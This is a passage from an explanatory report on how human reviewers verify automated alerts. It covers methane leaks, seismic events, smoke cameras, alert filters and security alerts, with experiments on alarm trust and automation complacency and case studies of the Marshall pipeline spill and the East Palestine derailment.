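Because analysts search the images themselves, they also found 1,076 leaks that the software had missed. These made up 27% of all verified leaks, so the software's measured recall was 73%. Its true recall is lower, since the table doesn't include leaks that both missed. The software's recall was higher on oil and gas sites (79%) than on coal mines (63%), which often lie in mountains where plumes take different shapes. The leaks it missed also tended to be smaller.

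A company's response sometimes independently confirms that an alert was real. In Libya, an alert led an operator to discover that the wind had blown out a flare, and the operator relit it in June 2025. In Oman, operators traced emissions to a faulty valve and a leaking flowline and repaired both within 48 hours of being notified. Růžička and colleagues describe four such cases, of which only the Libyan one came from the software in live use. These four successes were not selected at random, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

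NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has added a much stricter version of this software ahead of its three human reviewers, who work in sequence. Reviewer 1 searches the day's EMIT scenes and outlines possible plumes, Reviewer 2 compares each with other dates and with the background, and Reviewer 3 makes the final analysis before publication. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic "Reviewer 0", which was added in January 2026. Reviewer 0 uses UNEP's networks to outline a plume, then compares the light from inside the outline with light from similar ground just outside. It sends an alert only if the difference closely matches the way methane absorbs light.

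From January to March 2026, Reviewer 0 processed 7,976 scenes and sent 46 alerts. Analysts judged 43 correct and one incorrect, and counted the other two (a possible plume tail and an uncertain case) as neither. Precision before human review was thus at least 93%, compared with about 14% for UNEP's alerts from the same instrument. The physical check accounts for some of this gain, but NASA also chose to accept missing smaller plumes. UNEP's software raises about six alerts per EMIT scene, while Reviewer 0 raises one per 173 scenes. The team gives no recall for the live system.

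A larger trial gave a less favourable result. The team ran the same software, with the same strict threshold, on about 46,000 archived scenes from 2024 and 2025, which produced 646 alerts. Reviewer 1 had already outlined 399 of these as plumes. Of those, NASA had published 366, a later reviewer had rejected 25, and eight were still waiting for review. Of the 247 alerts that were new to the catalogue, the team judged 157 real, rejected 37 and could not decide on 53. In total, people accepted 81% of the alerts and rejected about 10%.

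The 157 new plumes, which make up 30% of the 523 that people have now accepted, also suggest that human reviewers had missed real plumes. The paper estimates that the manual process missed at least 25% of large plumes. Many of the new plumes were in Southeast Asia, where clouds and a noisy signal make plumes hard to see, or in Australia, where quarries often cause false alerts. The people who judged the new plumes knew that the software had flagged them with high confidence, which may have made them more willing to accept doubtful cases.

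Some of the 25 plumes that a later reviewer rejected may also be real. Reviewers tend to reject a methane signal in a wilderness area with no visible infrastructure, even though a leaking pipeline can produce one. Requiring three people to agree produces a catalogue with very few false positives but omits some real leaks.

The software saved analysts time. They needed about 26 minutes to verify and outline a real plume and 10 minutes to reject a plausible false one, which comes to 13 minutes a day at Reviewer 0's alert rate. Searching the same three months of scenes manually would have taken 81 hours, or close to an hour a day, not counting outlining, though it would also have found smaller plumes. Reviewer 0 also cut the delay before an analyst saw a large leak from more than a month in some cases to about a day.

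One alert led to a follow-up image from another satellite, taken six days after EMIT's detection. It showed no plume. The team concluded that the leak had stopped, which is plausible, but the image would also have shown no plume if the alert had been false.

### Earthquakes and nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization uses a worldwide network of seismic stations to detect underground nuclear explosions. Software combines signals from several stations into candidate events, such as earthquakes or explosions, and publishes them in a list called a bulletin. Experts then review each candidate and issue a corrected bulletin.

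*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the automatic and reviewed bulletins for 587,407 automatic events from October 2013 to November 2023. Of these events, 41.63% had a counterpart in the reviewed bulletin, so more than 58% count as rejected. A counterpart had to lie within 5 degrees (about 550 km) and 60 seconds of the automatic event and share signals from at least two stations. Some of the "rejected" events may therefore be real ones that the experts moved beyond those limits.

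The seismic software's precision of 42% before review is far higher than UNEP's 9%. One likely reason is that the software creates an event only when signals from several stations match, which removes much of the noise at any single station. Review can then remove many of the remaining errors, partly because the experts use evidence that the software does not. The software builds an event from the stations that recorded a signal, while the experts also look at those that recorded nothing. If a station should have picked up an event of that size and did not, the event is probably false.

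Cohen and colleagues treat the reviewed bulletin as the truth, so their data cannot be used to measure the bulletin's error rates. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) compared both bulletins with an outside catalogue, using two weeks of data from the western United States in early 2008, just after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Wells, Nevada.

| Bulletin | Precision | Recall |
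|---|---|---|
| Last automatic version | 51% | 6.4% |
| After expert review | Nearly 100% | 9% |

Moore and Russell tested the last automatic bulletin, while Cohen and colleagues used the first, which later processing improves. The 51% figure is therefore not evidence that the software was better in 2008 than in the later dataset.

Recall looks very low mainly because of the outside catalogue used to measure it. The catalogue combines data from regional earthquake networks, a dense array of movable stations, and instruments that the University of Nevada set up to record the aftershocks. These instruments were close enough to pick up very small tremors. The treaty network has far fewer stations, spread over the whole world, and normally needs signals from three of them to create an event, so it had no chance of detecting most of the small aftershocks.

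The result also depends on which events are counted. Between January and March 2008, the catalogue contained 24 events with no earlier earthquakes within 50 km, the kind that matters most for detecting a secret test. The automatic bulletin found six of them, or 25%. The sample is tiny, but the same software scored 6.4% on the aftershocks.

The sparse network recorded traces of many events that neither the automatic bulletin nor the experts reported, so its sparseness does not explain all of the misses. Moore and Russell's software, which analyses the full recordings instead of a list of detected signals, found 19.3% of the events at the same 51% precision. With a lower threshold it found 33%, but precision fell to 14%. Some of the software's "false" events may be real ones that the dense catalogue missed, such as a probable explosion at the Black Thunder Mine.

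Review also raised recall, from 6.4% to 9%. The two-stage formulas show that recall cannot rise when reviewers only accept or reject alerts, so the seismic experts must have added events that the software missed, or corrected the locations of others to match the catalogue. UNEP's analysts raised recall in the same way, by working with the underlying data.

A fairer test of the reviewed bulletin would count only events that the treaty network could have found. Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), who work for the treaty organisation, came closer to this in *International Data Centre*. They used recordings of known earthquakes as templates to search the organisation's data for similar signals, and wrote that the reviewed bulletin probably misses between 50% and 70% of events.

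That range seems to give the missing events as a percentage of those already in the bulletin, not of all events. In one North Atlantic aftershock sequence, the method added 26 events to the 38 in the bulletin, an increase of 68%, but those 26 make up only 41% of the combined 64. The team also expected the bulletin to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 if the organisation adopted the method, which would mean that the existing bulletin was missing a third to a half of the events.

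Bobrov and colleagues gave some examples that are hard to dismiss, even though they were arguing for their own new method. After a Chinese earthquake, analysts checked 45 of the method's new candidates and accepted 36. After the magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Sumatra in April 2012, the method found five events within 24 hours that all seven selected stations had recorded but that were missing from the reviewed bulletin. The largest had a magnitude of 4.95. The team called this unacceptable for nuclear-test monitoring, since someone could hide a test among the aftershocks. The analysts had a heavy workload, as the reviewed bulletin lists about 350 aftershocks in the first 16 hours.

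### The smoke-camera pilot

The pilot that EPRI reported on ran until the end of the 2021 fire season. Pacific Gas and Electric had access to 13 Pano camera stations and Portland General Electric to two, out of the 23 that Pano then operated in the western United States. The report says the false-positive rate fell from about 1.6% in late July to 0.37% in early October. It also says that more than 50 wildfire alerts went to utility customers after review, with an accuracy above 90%. The false-positive rate and the accuracy figure cannot be compared, so they do not show the effect of review.

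EPRI attributes the fall from 1.6% to 0.37% to better models. Review does not explain it, because Pano's review centre was checking alerts throughout the pilot.

The two figures must also have different denominators. If 0.37% were the share of the software's alerts that were false, 99.6% of the October alerts would have been correct before anyone checked them, while up to 10% of the alerts sent to utilities were wrong. Review would have increased the share of false alerts, which is hard to believe.

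The rate must therefore be a share of something much more numerous than alerts, possibly panoramas, though the report does not say. If 23 stations each complete one panorama a minute, they produce 33,120 a day, and 0.37% of those would be about 120 false alerts a day, down from 530 in July. In that case the reviewers removed nearly all of the false alerts, and the software alone would have been of little use to a utility. The published rate also fits a different denominator, such as hours of monitoring, in which case the reviewers had far less to do.

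The accuracy above 90% is easier to interpret because it is the precision of the alerts that reached customers, although 50 alerts is a small sample. If 46 of the 50 were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from 81% to 97%. The project also planned to count missed fires, but the published results do not include that count.

The closest available measure of recall comes from a trial on test fires in vegetation. By November, the system detected 60% of them within 4 minutes and 85% within 10 minutes. It may have detected the remaining 15% later or missed them completely. These times are counted from when smoke first became visible in the camera images, so they exclude any time a fire spends hidden behind a ridge. All of these results are for the 2021 models and should not be used as performance figures for the cameras that utilities are buying now.

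### Filters that act before the operator

When software discards alerts before anyone sees them, evaluators usually compare the number of alerts that enter the filter with the number that leave it. A large reduction is easy to achieve and measure. It is harder to determine how many of the discarded alerts were real.

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at a large internet company, where most of the cloud systems raised at least 200 alerts a minute. The filter adds an imaginary alert that goes off every minute and learns which real alerts tend to appear alongside it. It treats those as noise, on the assumption that an alert nearly always present means little. After training on six days of data from four systems, it removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of the alerts from the next three days. Keeping only the alerts marked as most severe would have removed about 84%.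 On one gaming platform, the daily total fell from 300,000 to about 15,000.

The paper reports an F1 score of 0.92 for the critical alerts on that platform, which are those that engineers had linked to an actual incident. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it weights them equally. A filter would score 0.92 if it kept every critical alert but 15% of what it kept was noise, or if it kept no noise but discarded 15% of the critical alerts. An engineer would barely notice the extra noise, but the lost alerts could lead to a long outage.

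The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 to 21 minutes. This drop cannot be attributed to the filter alone, because another part of the system also explained the remaining alerts to engineers and suggested fixes.

The company had engineers decide whether to make permanent changes to the rules that generate alerts. They accepted 375 of the 1,174 changes its software proposed, or 32%. They accepted about 81% of the proposals to merge duplicate rules but, despite being flooded with alerts, only 11% of those that changed when a rule applies, for instance by silencing a daily spike.

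A pipeline operator should be careful about treating a constant alert as noise. A slow leak can also raise the same alert every minute for days, and a filter that screens out constant alerts might learn to ignore it.

Cohen and colleagues filtered seismic events more cautiously, setting the threshold so that 95% of the events that experts had accepted would pass. On 61,658 events from the last year of the data, the best version of the filter removed 72% of the events that experts had rejected. A simpler version, whose decisions an expert could understand, removed 59%.

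If 42% of that year's events were real, as in the whole dataset, the best version would have removed about 25,800 false events and about 1,300 real ones before expert review, raising precision from 42% to about 71%. Whether losing 1,300 real events is acceptable depends on which ones they are. The team kept an event's location out of the final decision because a country planning a secret test could exploit a filter that was stricter in some regions than in others.

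Filters that keep learning are harder to judge, because the alerts they catch change over time. Ndichu and Ozawa (2026), in *STRAL*, tested one for security centres by replaying recorded alerts in their original order, without analysts. When the pattern of its scores changes, the filter asks for the correct answers to a small selection of recent alerts and updates itself. In the replay these answers were always immediate and correct, which real analysts could not match. The researchers compared it with an identical filter that never changed. On their largest dataset, with about 845,000 alerts of which 16,077 were important, the results were:

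| | Fixed filter | Learning filter |
|---|---|---|
| Important alerts passed on | 5,805 | 6,477 |
| Recall | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| False alerts passed on | 1,400 | 3,517 |
| Precision | 80.6% | 64.8% |

Recall rose by about four percentage points, a net gain of 672 important alerts. The learning filter caught 3,000 that the fixed filter had missed, but it missed 2,328 that the fixed filter had caught, or 40% of the fixed filter's total. A monthly report that gave only recall would show the improvement but not the alerts that analysts had stopped receiving. The losses were concentrated among types of alert that the filter had seen in its original training, where recall fell from 52% to 47%, while recall for new types rose from 18% to 32%.

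The pattern was the same when the researchers replayed the full dataset of about 8.5 million alerts. Recall rose from 29.7% to 39.8%, as the learning filter gained 25,884 important alerts and lost 9,709. For every million unimportant alerts, the number passed on rose from 86 to 4,226. On two much smaller datasets, the filter removed a few false alerts and lost no important ones.

Ndichu and Ozawa also tried a safeguard that accepts an update only if the update does no worse on past alerts with known answers. On the 845,000 alerts it rejected all 71 proposed updates, so detections did not change. It still required 3,550 answers, compared with 2,000 without the safeguard, and analysts in a real centre would have to supply them. On another dataset it reduced false alerts from 522 to 471 but lost two real detections, because a good result on past alerts does not guarantee one on future alerts.

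## How well do operators tell real alerts from false ones?

Monitoring records that rely on operators' own verdicts cannot show how often those verdicts are wrong. Experimenters know in advance which alerts are true, so they can measure *s* and *f*, the shares of true and false alerts that people confirm. Their results suggest people sort alerts fairly well when they have good evidence and little else to do.

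### Intrusion alerts with known answers

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington played junior security analysts. Every alert concerned "impossible travel", meaning one account had logged in from two cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in less time than the trip would take. Such logins are often innocent, for example when a private network disguises the user's location. Participants saw the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood of a private network. A playbook gave normal travel times and a level of concern for each city. Participants then escalated each alert to a senior analyst or dismissed it. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their verdicts were right.

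Each participant judged 50 alerts. False alerts made up 50% of the set for one group and 86% for the other. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check, which left 51 participants.

| | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Alerts shown to each | 25 true, 25 false | 7 true, 43 false |
| Median recall | 83% | 86% |
| Mean recall | 78% | 69% |
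| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Mean precision | 80% | 42% |
| Mean share of verdicts correct | 75% | 76% |
| Median time for the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the drop in precision comes from the second group's larger share of false alerts. The first group saw equal numbers of true and false alerts, so a precision of 80% means they escalated true alerts at four times the rate of false ones. If people with the same skill judged 7 true alerts and 43 false ones, the odds that an escalated alert was real would be 4 × 7/43, or about 0.65, which is a precision of 39%. That accounts for 41 of the 47 percentage points between the two medians. The paper nevertheless concludes that a detector with "only" 50% false alerts would make analysts significantly more accurate.

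The averages support the same conclusion. Mean recall and the mean share of correct verdicts together imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alerts and the second about 23%. The second group escalated more false alerts per person (about ten, compared with seven) only because it had more to judge. Applying the first group's average error rates to the second group's alerts gives a precision of 31%. This differs from 39% because averaging individual precisions does not give the precision of all the verdicts pooled. The observed median of 33% lies between 31% and 39%.

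The effect on recall is less certain. Mean recall was nine points lower in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant in that group had only seven true alerts, so one extra miss lowered that person's recall by 14 points. With a measure this coarse, a real drop in recall could easily go undetected.

The second group also took about 40% longer per alert, averaging 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6 in the first group, a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the second group put more effort into verification, or saw too few true alerts to learn what one looks like. A simpler possibility is that false alerts take longer to judge. If everyone took 24 seconds to judge a false alert and 8 to judge a true one, the different mix of alerts in each group would explain the whole gap. The researchers did not compare review times for true and false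 alerts, so the cause is unclear.

The paper describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues that gives some support to the idea that people need to see true alerts. They trained people on sets of alerts in which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then tested everyone on a set with 32%. People trained on the 52% set caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. The paper also cites a study which found that knowing the particular network helped people more than general security expertise did.

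### When almost nothing is real

Even in the harder version of the intrusion task, 14% of alerts were true, compared with 1.8% in the running example. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested a rate closer to the example's. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. On such a curve, going from 2% to 1% lowers accuracy as much as going from 20% to 10%, so accuracy falls fastest when attacks are already rare. The estimate at the 1% rate is rough, because each participant saw only three attacks.

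As automatic filters remove more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become worse at spotting them, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". A more precise detector has the opposite effect on an alert queue, because it makes real events more common among the alerts operators see. The paradox still applies to the data that raised no alert, where a better detector leaves fewer events to find. It is also another reason to be careful with low alert thresholds, which make true alerts rarer in the queue.

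### Crying wolf

Researchers separately measure two ways people respond to an alarm system. *Compliance* means acting on an alert as if the event were real. *Reliance* means doing nothing while the system is silent. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are correct (precision), and reliance only on how often silence is correct. The "cry-wolf" effect occurs when false alerts make people respond slowly to later ones or ignore them.

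The four experiments by Manzey and colleagues show how much this effect depends on whether people can check the alarms. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. A container arrived about every ten seconds, and an alarm flagged those that seemed faulty. The students could send a container back for rework or let it pass. Between containers, they did arithmetic to order supplies. They knew how often the alarm was right but had no other information about the containers.

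By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time acted on almost all of them. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of their alarms, another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on almost every alarm.

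Ignoring the alarms made sense in this task. Students lost as many points for an unnecessary rework as for a missed fault, so a student with no other evidence scored best by ignoring any alarm that was more likely to be false than real. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic. A pipeline company would weigh the two errors very differently, but its operators may still behave like the students if they are rewarded for keeping up with other tasks.

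In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed whether the container was really faulty. Checking interrupted their arithmetic for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them, and nobody in that group ignored more than 90%.

This group also made the best decisions, responding correctly to 98% of alarms. The group whose alarms were right 70% of the time responded correctly to only 82%, because its members more often acted without checking. The 98% figure is high partly because only 10% of that group's alarms were real, so ignoring every alarm would have been correct 90% of the time. But even if all of that group's errors had been dismissals of real alarms, it would still have caught 80% of the real ones.

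To reach this accuracy, students gave up some of their other work. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, they completed an average of 60.5 supply orders, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. The pattern barely changed when a third experiment, with 60 students, made each check more laborious (about 14 seconds). Only three students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The extra task in the last experiment weakened the benefit of checking, so competing work seems to harm alert review more than the effort of the check itself.

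The checks in these experiments always revealed the truth, but an analyst zooming in on a hazy ridge may spend much longer than eight seconds and still be unable to tell whether the alert is real.

### Distrusting the silence

False alerts can also affect what people do when there is no alert. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment in which 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. Some had no help with the gauge, while others had an automatic aid that was perfect, gave false alarms or missed failures.

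The aid with false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Students agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones. By the two-stage formula, their review raises precision from 56% to 77%. But they were worse than students with no aid at telling failures from normal readings. They also took an average of 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.9 seconds for students with no aid responding to the same failures.

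This aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. But their joystick control during the silent periods was worse than that of students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge more, but responded to its alarms just as quickly as students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage general trust because they are more noticeable than misses. Each group had only eight students, and one student was left out of the analysis, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

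Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar asymmetry when an aid made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit, as if screening luggage, while a red or green signal showed the aid's result. In the two groups that tested reliance, green was right 90% of the time, but students took it into account only when red was right 95% of the time, not when red was right 75% of the time. Changing the reliability of green had no measurable effect on how students responded to red.

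The students would have done better by following the signals alone. With the weaker aids, the signal alone had a *d′* (the measure of detection ability used by Meyer and Kuchar) of 1.93, but students who had both signal and image reached only 1.64 and 1.46 in the two aided blocks. With the stronger aids, the figures were 3.03 for the signal and 2.05 and 2.39 for the students. Half of the images contained the digit, which is very different from the base rate in infrastructure monitoring. Still, the students trusted a good signal too little, which is one of the mistakes Meyer and Kuchar describe.

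### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

Air traffic control offers a field test of the cry-wolf effect. Software there warns controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 495 such alerts at centers that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centers.

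Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones. Those controllers did not respond more slowly, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference version of the study, also found no link between a center's false-alert rate and how often aircraft came too close.

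These results fit the chemical-plant experiments, because controllers can check every alert against their own radar picture, which they already have in mind when the alert arrives. A vendor's analyst who first looks at a hillside when the software flags it lacks that prior knowledge, so the controllers' record is better evidence about control rooms where operators follow the whole process than about such analysts.

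This evidence also applies to a moderate share of false alerts, and some alerting systems produce a much larger share. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US centers of the same type were nuisances. They based the estimates on how long alerts lasted, how many received a response and when it came. This method could count a true alert as a nuisance because a controller ignored it, but a study of crying wolf needs to detect true alerts that controllers ignored.

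In West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Two true alerts are too few to measure whether controllers had begun to overlook true alerts.

### Too many alarms, or too little to see

One fault in an industrial plant can set off dozens of alarms within minutes, because each affected pump, tank and valve triggers its own. Engineers call this an alarm flood. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, sets limits on the number of alarms one operator should receive. In normal operation, it rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. After a disturbance, it rates up to ten alarms in the first ten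 minutes as manageable.

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, has similar limits. It treats about 150 alarms a day as very likely acceptable and about 300 as the most that one operator position can manage. It gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood.

The 5,090 daily alerts in the running example would need 17 operator positions under the upper ISA limit, but would keep fewer than two people busy at 30 seconds per review. The figures differ so much because the standard concerns alarms that require a response from someone who is also running a plant, while a dedicated reviewer may only need to judge a picture. The limit is a reasonable guide for a control-room operator but far too strict for a review centre. The rate from the intrusion experiment, about three or four alerts a minute, is too lenient because those participants worked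 for around 15 minutes and had no other duties. A manager cannot tell from either figure how many alerts a reviewer can judge well over a twelve-hour shift.

Too few events can also be a problem. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In her 1999 guide to security technology for US schools, Mary Green drew on experiments at Sandia National Laboratories to warn that most people's attention to video screens falls well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes. The guide gives no detection rates to support that limit.

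Alerts reduce this problem because they tell operators when to look. The decline matters more when operators search unflagged data, since they may watch empty hillsides for hours. Fire dispatchers who are expected to catch what the software misses may catch less of it late in a shift than in the first few minutes.

### Marshall: leak alarms with a ready explanation

On July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. The company's leak-detection software raised an alarm within five minutes, but staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the staff's reviews of the alarms in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

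The software alerted an operator at the Edmonton control center when the measured oil flow differed too much from its model's prediction. The operator told a shift lead, who nearly always passed the alarm to a specialist analyst. A common cause of false alarms was column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms where the pressure is low. The model assumed a pipe full of liquid, so the bubble made its results unreliable.

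| Time | Evidence | What the staff concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures in the last minute of a planned shutdown, and pressure alarms appear | The operator does not recognise a rupture |
| 6:03 p.m. | The software raises its most severe type of leak alarm | An analyst blames column separation, and the alarm clears because the flow has stopped |
| 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | Leak alarms return during a restart, and the pressure leaving the Marshall pump station never exceeds 3 psi | A second analyst blames column separation, and pumping continues |
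| 6:35 a.m. | Staff discuss why much less oil is arriving than they pumped | The analyst calls the alarm "false", and a supervisor suggests another attempt |
| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | More alarms appear during a second restart, and the pressure never exceeds 4 psi | Staff shut the line down and tell the next shift about column separation |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker reports oil on the ground | Staff begin closing valves within five minutes |

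The pipeline released about 843,000 gallons of oil, 81% of which the staff pumped in during the two restarts. They could have avoided most of the spill if they had accepted the first leak alarm. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with crude oil exposure, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

The analysts rejected the alarms mainly because they saw column separation on their displays, which could not distinguish a false alarm from a true one. A rupture also leaves a void in the pipe, and the software shows that void as column separation, so the analysts learned almost nothing from it about whether the pipe was leaking. In the two-stage formula, a check that gives the same result for leaks and for harmless bubbles has equal *s* and *f*, so it cannot improve precision, however carefully an analyst performs it.

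Past experience made column separation seem likely. The second analyst told investigators that it caused three of every five calls in a typical shift. The pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz estimated in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 99 of 100 leak alarms are false. The staff's base rate was reasonable for leak alarms in general but did not fit this line. The control center had attributed only three alarms on the line to column separation since July 2009, none of them near Marshall. The land there is also fairly flat, and bubbles tend to form at high points.

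Better evidence was available during the first restart. The operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the receiving terminal in Sarnia had taken in only about 71,000 gallons by the end. The operator remarked that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". The terminal's operator also raised the possibility of a leak and said that the analyst dismissed it. A leak was the correct explanation, but neither operator persuaded the staff who decided whether to restart.

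It was also unclear who was responsible for deciding whether to start the line. Under their written procedure, the analysts were to report that the software was unreliable during column separation and leave that decision to the operator. The control-center staff expected a verdict of "valid" or "false" and treated "false" as clearance to restart. The analyst later said the operator was supposed to examine the pressures and decide whether there was a leak, so each side could believe that the other had ruled one out.

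Enbridge already had a rule to prevent this. In 1991, staff at the same control center had blamed alarms on column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into a ruptured line in Minnesota for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes. In 2010, a shift lead instead used a draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe had passed. That procedure applied to known column separation, so staff had to assume column separation was the cause before they could use it.

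Before the gas worker called, an operator on the third shift went back to the recorded pressures, saw the large drop at Marshall during the original shutdown and told a shift lead. Two earlier shifts had accepted an explanation that went unquestioned until this new reviewer checked the original data.

Training is a more plausible factor in the failure than the number of alarms, which was too low to explain it. Analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per twelve-hour shift in 2010, far below the general alarm limits in EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2. Operators practised leaks on simulators that did not include the leak software's alarms, and Enbridge did not train operators, shift leads and analysts together. The NTSB recommended team training twice a year. It also told the company to make leak detection accurate during startups, shutdowns and column separation, when staff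 had learned to distrust its alarms.

### East Palestine: an alert that nobody read

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. The NTSB found that trackside detectors had measured the bearing at 38°F above the air temperature at Sebring, 103°F above at Salem and 253°F above at East Palestine. The railroad required crews to stop and inspect a bearing at least 170°F above the air temperature, and treated a reading above 200°F as critical. Only the last detector triggered an alarm for the crew, and the train derailed as they were bringing it to a stop.

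The Salem detector, about 20 miles earlier, had sent a low-priority alert to the railroad's monitoring desk in Atlanta. According to PBS, the one person covering the desk for the whole network was working from home and did not see the alert. WFMJ's *Norfolk Southern worker says he was simultaneously managing other trains* reports that the analyst, Gary Rambo, told investigators he was handling alerts for three other trains at the time. He said his job involved tracking roughly 300 train alerts and that more staff would help catch ones like this. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said he had no formal lunch or toilet breaks.

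The desk was overloaded before the derailment, but reading the alert would not have stopped the train under the rules then in force. PBS reports that those rules required no action after a single elevated reading. The detectors had picked up the problem, but the threshold for stopping a train and the rules for the desk left no way to act on it in time.

Norfolk Southern later put two people on duty and was trying to add a third. The extra staff make it more likely that someone will read a low-priority alert. Reading it can prevent a derailment only if the rules also let the analyst act on a bearing that has warmed by 65°F between two detectors, even if it is below the limit for stopping the train.

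## When do operators stop checking, and what keeps them checking?

The analyst at Norfolk Southern's desk had too many trains to read every alert. Operators with plenty of time can stop checking too, because the software is usually right and a closer look seldom changes the outcome. This problem has two forms. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking by someone who has come to expect a system to be right, such as a dispatcher who no longer watches the hillsides because the software usually finds the smoke first. *Automation bias* is following the system's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking at the other evidence available. For example, an analyst might confirm a fire because the software has drawn a rectangle on the screen, although the time-lapse shows dust behind a tractor.

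Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguished automation bias from complacency by how a reliable aid first fails. Automation bias appears when the aid gives wrong advice, and complacency when it gives none. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a person who takes the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is happening is also following the software's output.

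### How checking fades

Suppose 19 out of 20 alerts in a review centre are real. A new analyst plays the time-lapse and looks at a second camera for every alert. These checks usually confirm what the software indicated, while other alerts wait. One busy afternoon, the analyst skips the second camera and nothing bad happens. After a few months of this, the analyst just glances at the rectangle, presses "confirm" and spends the time saved on the rest of the queue. A false alert looks like the others at a glance, so the analyst confirms it too.

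Operators can also stop checking when most alerts are false. In the running example, an analyst who rejected every alert unseen would be right 98.2% of the time but miss every fire. This habit comes from distrust of the alerts rather than trust in them, but in both cases the analyst has learned that checking rarely changes the verdict.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated flight task while software watched the engine gauges. They missed many of the software's failures, especially if its reliability had been constant. The problem disappeared when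 watching the gauges was their only task.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. Their model attributes both problems to a changing mix of the person, the situation and the automation, so the same operator may check carefully on a quiet night and hardly at all during a storm.

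### When skipping a check makes sense

Some researchers have objected to the word "complacency" because it sounds like a fault. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove that anyone was complacent. A person with several displays cannot watch them all constantly, so even the best checking schedule will miss a failure that falls between two checks. By their standard, operators are complacent only if they check less often than the best schedule requires.

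In the running example, that standard depends heavily on what the operator skips. Operators can sensibly skip most of the unflagged windows, because finding one missed event there takes more than 800 hours of searching. Among the alerts, they find a real event for every 28 minutes of checking, which is well worth the time if the event is a wildfire.

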